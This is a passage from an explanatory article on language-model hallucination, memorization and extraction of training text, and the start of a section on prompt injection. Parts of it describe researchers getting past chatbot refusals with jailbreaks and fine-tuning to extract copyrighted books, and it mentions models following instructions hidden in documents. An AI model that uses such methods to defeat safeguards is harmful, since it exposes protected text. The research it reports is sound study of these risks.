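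Tools can remove most of the steps, as with the ciphers. If the model writes a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, its accuracy hardly depends on the number of moves, but a single mistake in the program can make every move wrong. The chains, checks and tools of 2026's frontier models should therefore let them solve much longer problems than those at which the Qwen3 models failed. But the tests by He and colleagues covered only open models, so we can't tell from their percentages how much longer.

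## Why do models state false facts with confidence?

Models also fail on questions that need no chain of steps. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call this a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.

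### How facts get into the weights

A language model stores Einstein's birthday in its weights, not in a table it can consult. Each time a training document gives the date, the training program adjusts the weights so that "14 March" becomes a little more probable after similar text. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that traced factual recall to the feed-forward blocks. In simplified form, the first matrix of a block detects a pattern, such as Einstein's name in a sentence about his birth, and the second adds numbers that raise the logits of the right date.

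A single mention of a fact changes a model's weights very little, because each update averages over millions of tokens and a birthday that appears in one obituary contributes only a handful of them. Later updates change the same weights to fit other text. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, which all push the weights in the same direction. This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 was much better at giving the birthdays of people who are mentioned often.

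The form of an answer appears in training text far more often than any particular fact. Every sentence about a birth trains the model to put a date after "was born on", whether or not it ever learns the right date for a given person. If it hasn't learned the date, the logits still favor dates in general, the sampling program picks one, and the sentence reads as fluently as a correct one about Einstein.

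Training text also stops at a fixed date, the knowledge cutoff. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* lists outdated information among the flaws a model inherits from its training data. If a country elects a new president after the cutoff, the training text names only the old one as president, perhaps thousands of times, and this repetition makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Models are probably also less reliable on events from the last months before the cutoff, because people write about an event for years and the training text includes only the earliest of that writing. A search tool helps if the model uses it, but a model may not search when it can already produce a confident answer.

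### The reversal curse

A model can also recall a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent's name.

The training objective explains much of the gap between how well models name a celebrity's parent and how well they name the parent's celebrity child. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the probability of her name after his, but not of his name after hers, because the loss doesn't include that prediction. Web text also mentions Cruise far more often than his mother, so testing models on celebrities can't show whether the gap comes from the order of the names or from how often each name appears. Berglund and colleagues therefore trained models on invented facts in one order and asked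 about them in the other. The models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, where attention can draw on it directly. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) later reduced the problem by also training on text in reverse order, with the names kept intact. Ordinary web text has a similar effect for famous facts because it states them in both orders. The reversal curse is therefore most likely for facts that documents nearly always state in one order.

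### Why true training text still leads to errors

False statements in the training data cause some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would cause hallucinations even if every document were true. They compare writing an answer with what should be an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid.

Let V be the set of valid answers and E the set of plausible wrong ones. Half of the items in the validity test come from the training text, and half are random wrong answers. Any language model can take this test if it accepts an answer when its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong answers, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

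error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the probability that the model writes a wrong answer. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model writes answers above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. It is a weak measure of calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model that gave these answers too much or too little probability could lower its loss simply by rescaling them.

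In the proof, a wrong answer that the model classifies as valid has a probability above a threshold of 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. If the model classifies valid answers as wrong, it has given them too little probability. A well-calibrated model still writes answers from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training text. Few of the ones it writes can be valid, so most must be wrong.

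Suppose a model must name a person's birthday that never appears in its training text. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold for accepting a date is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

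The proof applies to any system that fits the distribution of text well, even if it isn't a transformer or wasn't trained to predict the next token. This supports the earlier suspicion that other training objectives would have similar effects.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive that a base model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. A tester could calculate that share for a body of text. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

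The rule relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains ten birthday statements: four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three private individuals. Three of the ten are about people who appear only once, so the chance that the next statement is about someone new is about 30%. The share of such statements is therefore an estimate of how much the text leaves out, not a prediction that the model will get those three birthdays wrong.

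The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-offs and N is the number of training statements. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That is true only for very large N. With perfect calibration, the formula gives 7.7% for a million statements and 18% for a hundred million.

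The rule fits the fact that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since text mentions capitals constantly. It explains errors about books and articles less well. Authors publicize their work, so most titles should appear several times, yet models are notorious for making up references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't contradict the rule, which sets only a lower bound on errors. They suggest that neural networks store titles poorly. That may be right, but it means that a model can be inaccurate even when few of the facts in its training text appear only once.

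### Grading that rewards guessing

Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. A program that answers from a list of known answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be a very poor model of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short summary of the research, likewise argues that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining (declining to answer) when uncertain.

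Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead of admitting they don't know because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will rank higher than one that admits when it doesn't know.

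A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 75%. At 80% confidence an answer is worth 0.2 points, and at 60% it loses 0.6. The birthday guess loses almost 3. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, so a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

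To see how grading affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues gave four models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. The table shows the results in percent, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
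|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers by 10 to 32 percentage points, but it also reduced right answers by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the grading rule in the question. When the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a 1-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models can therefore adjust somewhat to the stakes. But with the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

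The experiment shows that accuracy scores would lead a developer to reject a useful safeguard, but nobody trained the same model under two grading rules to see whether one rule led to fewer hallucinations. Grading shapes behavior more directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the checker gives refusals no credit, and two of eight attempts are lucky guesses and six are honest refusals, training makes the guesses more likely and the refusals less likely.

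Another objection is that real users hardly ever state a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt states one and still guess in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves no category for a hedged answer, such as a date the model gives as its best guess. The proof about pretraining applies to well-calibrated base models, but nearly everyone uses post-trained models.

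### How a model decides whether it knows

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku either answers a question or declines. They described features, which are directions in the network's vectors that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features pushes the model to say that it can't answer, and this group is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress it. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially suppressed the refusal, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

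The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. If this explanation is right, obscure questions about fairly well-known people should produce more false answers than questions about unknown people. The evidence comes from a few examples in one model, and the method relies on a simplified copy of the network that captures only part of the computation.

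Nguyen and colleagues studied a similar decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model wrote its first token, they took the highest logit of any token that begins an answer and subtracted the highest logit of any token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know". If this difference, the margin, is positive, the model leans toward answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the top answering token about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

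The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones. But it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to typically about 5% of each network's attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Those in earlier layers pushed the model toward answering, and those in later layers were too weak to counteract this.

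In Anthropic's account, the model refuses by default and recognition switches the refusal off, whereas in this one the push toward an answer comes first. Both accounts may be correct, because they cover different models and different kinds of questions, and an unfamiliar name is easier to detect than a missing paragraph. Both suggest that a network can still answer when its internal state indicates that it lacks the information it needs. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the relevant parts of the network, and it was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own margin at predicting when to answer.

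### What post-training changes

Fine-tuning can teach a model to make factual claims that its knowledge doesn't support. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that a model learned new facts more slowly than facts that agreed with its existing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result as an initial drop in hallucinations followed by a rise. A likely reason is that training on answers the model can't derive from its weights teaches it to produce specific claims without support. Supervised fine-tuning on answers copied from a stronger model may carry the same risk, because the stronger model has learned more facts.

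SFT is also an unreliable way to correct facts. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026), Xue, Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions made from the models' own training examples. On average, the models persistently failed about 15% of them, even though training had converged. The causes they identify include missing background knowledge and conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining.

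Reinforcement learning can damage calibration. Before this stage, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so answers to which it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Afterwards it was much less well calibrated. In the ferry example, if the probabilities of 69%, 25% and 6% are accurate, a model that draws its answers from them is right 54% of the time, while one that always answers "noon" is right 69% of the time and gets more reward. Training therefore pushes the probability of "noon" toward 100%, although the evidence for it is no stronger than before.

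Training on reasoning tasks may make this worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions they should decline to answer, including ones with false premises or missing information. Reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

Two newer reasoning models show that such training doesn't have to produce guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, though its accuracy was slightly lower. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

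### What a hallucination rate measures

The same test results can yield very different hallucination rates, depending on which questions are counted. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to 28% of all questions and Claude Opus 4.5 to 30%. Of the questions each model tried to answer, Gemini got 28% wrong and Claude 45%. Gemini answered more questions correctly, but it rarely abstained on the rest. It gave a wrong answer to about 97% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 48% for Claude.

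Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, uses the last of these definitions in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to Live in the Future, a technology website, GPT-5.5 had a record accuracy of 57% on it in April 2026 and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. The hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to somewhat under 39% of the whole test.

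*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of all questions wrongly on a multilingual test of factual knowledge and was "unsure" on 55.2%. It answered about a third correctly, so more than a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. On a separate test, the model rejected false premises in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. This score measures more than factual knowledge, because rejecting a false premise also requires resisting the user's suggestion.

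*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a program that grades answers against a list of accepted ones may reject a correct answer because its wording isn't on the list.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines two error rates, the share of responses with any factual error and the share that repeat the flagged error. The first depends heavily on the length of the response, because each further claim, like each further reasoning step, is another chance to make a mistake. OpenAI reports substantially fewer errors than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the rates are much higher than in normal use because the test consists of difficult cases. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card gives hardly any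 details of the test, not even the number of items. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement could be due to chance.

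## What training text do models memorize, and when can it leak?

A model may be able to recite most of a famous novel even if it can't give a private person's birthday. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorization, where a model stores specific training text in its weights, from extraction, where the model writes that text out. A model must have memorized a passage to reproduce it from memory, but it may also have memorized passages that nobody manages to extract.

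Membership inference means determining whether a text the tester already has was in the training set. Chatbots can also repeat confidential text from their prompts, but that text comes from the context window, not the weights.

A match between a model's output and its training data doesn't always prove memorization. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence can do so whether or not it trained on that sentence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT reproduced both a *Star Trek* quote, which was probably in its training data, and some original prose, which was not. Short phrases can also match by chance. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and the more careful ones run the same test on comparable text that the model never trained on.

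### Why training stores some passages whole

Pretraining lowers a model's loss on whatever text comes up, and for most text, learning general patterns of language helps most. If a passage comes up many times, as statements of Einstein's birthday do, storing its exact words also lowers the loss.

The probability that a model writes a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives the passage's tokens. If a model gives each token of an ordinary 50-token passage a probability of 15%, the chance that it writes the whole passage is less than 1 in 10⁴¹. At 90% per token, the chance is still only 0.5%. A model will therefore reproduce a long passage only if it gives almost every token a probability near 100%, which rarely happens unless it has memorized the passage.

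Carlini and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that extraction is more likely when the passage occurs more often in the training data, the model is larger, or the prompt contains more of the passage. Repetition and model size affect what the model stores, while prompt length affects only how much of the stored text it reproduces, probably because a longer excerpt rules out other texts that begin in a similar way.

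### How much fits into the weights

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings to measure how much a model can store in total. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. If a program could use a trained model's probabilities to compress a string to 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604.

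The models, which had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, memorized small datasets completely. With more data, the amount they stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 complete strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision wasn't used to store data.

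*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with a different family of transformers and got about 0.78 bits per parameter instead of 3.6, so the figure varies between models. Both results come from small models, so they give only a rough idea of how much a large one can memorize.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Compression would help, but the model could still memorize only a small part of its training data. The limit doesn't determine which part, and that part could include a whole novel. A novel of 100,000 tokens, if stored at 3 bits per token, would take up only about a 100,000th of the model's capacity.

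Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. When the dataset was very small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset grew, they could complete a smaller share, until they completed training passages no more often than passages they had never trained on. The passages they could still complete were predictable text.

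In real training sets, some text appears more than once. Olmo 3's training set repeats its best web text by design, and famous passages are quoted in otherwise unrelated documents.

### Whole books in open models

Average rates of memorization can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They divided each book into overlapping 100-token windows, starting a new one every ten characters. For each window, they calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would write the next 50 exactly.

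An open model's logits give the probability of every token in a passage in a single pass, so the probability of generating the whole passage can be calculated without repeated sampling. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. The table shows how much memorization can differ between two books. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over Llama. Each figure is the percentage of the book covered by passages that reach the given probability.

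| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
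| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Most models had memorized very little of most books. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* from the first few words. The output scored 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

All three of Carlini's factors show up in these results. Longer prompts raised the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5% with 50 tokens to nearly 80% with 800. Llama 3.1 8B had memorized far less than Llama 3.1 70B. The most memorized books were often popular ones, which other documents quote at length. But the factors don't fully explain the differences between models of similar size. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% and 6% from DeepSeek and Qwen models. The DeepSeek and Qwen developers may have used different data or repeated it less often.

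Cooper and colleagues checked for false positives in two ways. They tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on one book, and it yielded only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. In books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotes came close to the 0.1% threshold. The threshold is therefore cautious, and the method probably underestimates memorization.

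Counting only exact copies also underestimates how much training text can be extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that 1.42% of Wikipedia passages could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B word for word, and 2.57% when small differences were allowed. For some passages, the model had no measurable chance of producing an exact copy but an over 85% chance of producing a near copy. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reported that approximate copies were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones in Google's own tests. Google detected no personal information in either kind of copy, and the Gemma 3 models reproduced less training text than their predecessors.

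### Why a single clean test proves little

If a prompt produces a memorized passage with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, ten samples will all omit the passage about 90% of the time. A tester needs about 229 samples for a 90% chance of seeing the passage, or about 2,300 if p is 0.1%. Testing can easily miss a leak this rare, but the leak can still matter in use, because if a million people sent the same prompt, the passage would appear about a thousand times.

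Testers of closed models often have to sample. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 does not provide token probabilities, so nobody outside the company can calculate p directly.

The formula also covers only one prompt. The same passage can be almost impossible to extract with one prompt and easy with another, as *Beloved* illustrates. In March 2026, the vulnerability database AVID (2026) published an automated scan of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller counterpart of gpt-oss-120b, for one type of data leak. The model passed 254 of 256 trials. If one of those prompts had a 0.1% chance of extracting a passage, using it for all 256 trials would have had only a 23% chance of extracting the passage at least once. A score of 99% on such a scan is evidence against frequent leaks of that type, but it provides almost no evidence about rare leaks or other prompts.

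*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model's weights may still contain a text even when attempts to extract it fail. The paper cites estimates that models memorize 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences.

### What came out of commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots, unlike open base models, are trained to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some also filter their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. In the most successful run for each model, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These percentages count only long, nearly exact passages.

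Gemini and Grok complied without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's refusals), but Claude and GPT-4.1 needed one, and GPT-4.1 still stopped after the first chapter. These results can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each. Their experiments covered eleven copyrighted books, and most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. Newer models have replaced all four, so the results show that safeguards can fail but not how well current ones work.

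Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced exact passages of up to about 460 words. Even models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced passages from other authors' books, so the text must have come from earlier training.

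The paper's best-known claim, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, has much weaker support. The figure includes any match of at least five words, combined across 100 answers per excerpt. Cooper, who co-wrote both book studies above, objects that such short phrases can arise by chance or from words in the summary. For example, a model given a summary in which Frodo and Sam decide to go down to the marsh could easily write a matching sentence without having memorized the original.

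Liu and colleagues report controls for chance matches between unrelated texts, but these don't measure how much a summary of the right passage helps. Their own results support part of the criticism, since in the tests on other authors' books, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 6% were in runs of 50 or more. There were exceptions, such as *Coraline*, where runs of at least 50 words in GPT-4o's output covered 69% of the book. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce long memorized passages, but poor evidence of how much of a typical book it would reproduce.

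Some court rulings have depended on whether a model stores its training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London found no infringement in the UK because the image generator Stable Diffusion does not itself store its training data. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court found that memorized text in a model's weights can be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. In two American cases, judges held that training can be fair use, but in both they noted that the writers who sued had not produced convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books.

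### Was a given text in the training set?

When a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that frontier models could reproduce reference solutions from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, almost word for word. Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in the training data without such obvious evidence. The simplest method checks whether the model's loss on the text is unusually low, but a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict.

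A stronger test of whether a model was trained on a text compares it with reference models, some trained on that text and some not. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web documents each. They measured success as the probability that a random text from the training set scores higher than a random text from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

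When models went through their training data once, as is typical, the attacks scored between 0.55 and 0.70, and larger models were not consistently easier to attack. Attacks worked better on repeated data, with the score rising from 0.62 to 0.74 when Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. An outsider can't afford to train many copies of a frontier model, so practical attacks should usually do worse than these.

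Morris and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fitting a formula to their own experiments. The formula predicts that the simple loss test is no better than guessing on a typical text once a model has trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 32B trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. But the formula assumes a training set without duplicates, so the test might still detect texts that occur many times.

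Several earlier studies reported higher scores, around 0.8, because they compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. A test can do well on such a comparison by detecting new topics and vocabulary, even if it can't detect whether a text was in the training data. A fair comparison needs texts of the same kind and period.

Success at membership inference also doesn't predict extraction. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in the training set, 713 were. Yet even the most extractable of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, or about a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt by the formula above. Even if a developer finds that nobody can extract a private document, an attacker may still be able to tell that it was in the training data.

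### Fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning data needs its own leak test. It is often a small set of private documents, such as a company's emails with customers, and developers commonly train on it several times. Hayes and colleagues found that repeated training makes membership inference easier. Texts that came late in training were also generally easier to detect, and fine-tuning comes last. However, they trained their models from scratch on web text, so the experiment suggests a higher risk for fine-tuning data but doesn't measure it.

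A model can still memorize text when developers limit how many weights training can change. Many developers leave the original weights fixed and train only a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapter capacity with random strings and found at least 2 bits per adapter parameter for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 2.5 megabytes, enough for many private emails.

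Post-training data can leak from finished models, too. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) recovered such data from open models by exploiting chat templates, which are usually introduced in post-training. Much of the output had the same content and structure as the training examples but different wording, so a search for exact matches would have missed it. A new base model trained on the recovered data gained part of the original model's performance. This suggests that models trained on another model's answers, as Olmo 3 Think was, may also learn some of that model's post-training data.

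Prompts used in reinforcement learning became more probable after training, even though this stage doesn't train the model to write prompts. The paper doesn't explain why. The method works only on open models, and the researchers left testing closed models to future work.

The risk of leaking preference data should depend on the training method. DPO trains the language model on the compared answers, so the model could memorize them. In classic RLHF, only the reward model trains on them, so the language model should be less likely to memorize them. However, a developer who releases the reward model could still expose them. These are predictions from how the methods work, not measured results.

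### What the defenses prevent

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a passage, which are the main reason models memorize it whole. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, models trained on enough unique text completed that text no better than text they hadn't seen. However, the models were small and the data had been cleaned very thoroughly. Deduplication at web scale misses copies with different wording and usually keeps quotations that are too short to trigger its filters. It also doesn't stop a developer from training on the same private dataset five times.

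**Differential privacy** limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models, it guarantees that

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where a smaller ε means stronger protection and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε at 0.1, for example, one example can change these probabilities by a factor of only about 1.1, apart from δ. Developers typically achieve this by capping each example's influence on an update and adding random noise.

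Training with differential privacy is the only defense here with a mathematical guarantee, which covers membership inference as well as extraction. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was, at its release, the largest open model trained this way from the start. Google's memorization test detected no exact or approximate copying, but the model was less capable than comparable models trained without the guarantee. The protection weakens when the same information occurs in many examples, so a phone number in a thousand documents gets much less protection than one in a single document.

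**Output filters** block text after the model has generated it. Liu and colleagues sometimes got an empty answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a notice that it had stopped because of "recitation". Such a filter can keep some copies from the user, but Ahmed and colleagues still recovered most of a *Harry Potter* book from the same model. A filter that looks only for exact matches will miss near copies (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). Filters also can't protect an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

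**Training a model to refuse** hides memorized text without removing it. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words and scored up to 92% on their measure of coverage. Coverage fell to 10–25% after instruction tuning and rose back to 50–80% after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels. Cooper points out that the measure exaggerates memorization, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large changes.

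**Unlearning** is further training meant to remove particular information from a finished model. The Llama experiment shows why it is weak evidence that a passage is gone if the model no longer reproduces it after such training, though the experiment didn't test unlearning itself. A tester should also fine-tune the model on unrelated text and check whether the passages come back.

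## Why do models mix up instructions, documents and confidential text?

A model can also leak text from its prompt, even if that text was never in its training data. The chat template uses markers to separate the operator's instructions, the user's question and any web page the model has opened, but these markers are tokens whose meaning the network has to learn. As a result, the model may follow instructions in a document it was only meant to read, or reveal confidential text from its prompt.

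### One sequence for everything

OpenAI's guide to the chat format of gpt-oss gives the token numbers for a short exchange. The answer "2 + 2 = 4." looks like this:

200006, 173781, 200005, 17196, 200008, 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13, 200002

The first number marks the start of a message, and 173781 is the word "assistant". Then 200005 introduces a channel, and 17196 is "final", the channel for text that the user sees. The content begins after 200008. The next eight numbers are the answer, and the sampling program stops at 200002.

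A longer example in the guide, about the weather in San Francisco, follows the same pattern. The sequence opens with 200006, the word "system", 200008, general information such as the current date, and 200007, which ends the message. The developer's message comes next, with an instruction to use a friendly tone and a description of the weather tool, followed by the user's question. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call that ends with 200012. The software runs the tool and adds a message with the tool's name in place of "user" or "system" and the result, sunny and 20 degrees, as its content.

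A standard transformer processes all of these tokens in the same way. The word "temperature" gets the same embedding and goes through the same layers whether it comes from the user or the weather service. The causal mask restricts which tokens can influence which, but only by their order. A token's vector can therefore encode its role only through attention to the markers, which may be thousands of tokens back in a long document. In half of gpt-oss-120b's layers, attention covers only the most recent 128 tokens, so most tokens in such a document can't attend directly to the markers in those layers.

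OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss to rank the roles, but *When Context Gets Root* (2026) says that ordinary chat data has a similar effect, because the answers in that data nearly always follow the system prompt. gpt-oss also depends on the exact format it was trained on. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a wrongly formatted prompt can cause a series of errors.

### How the two failures arise

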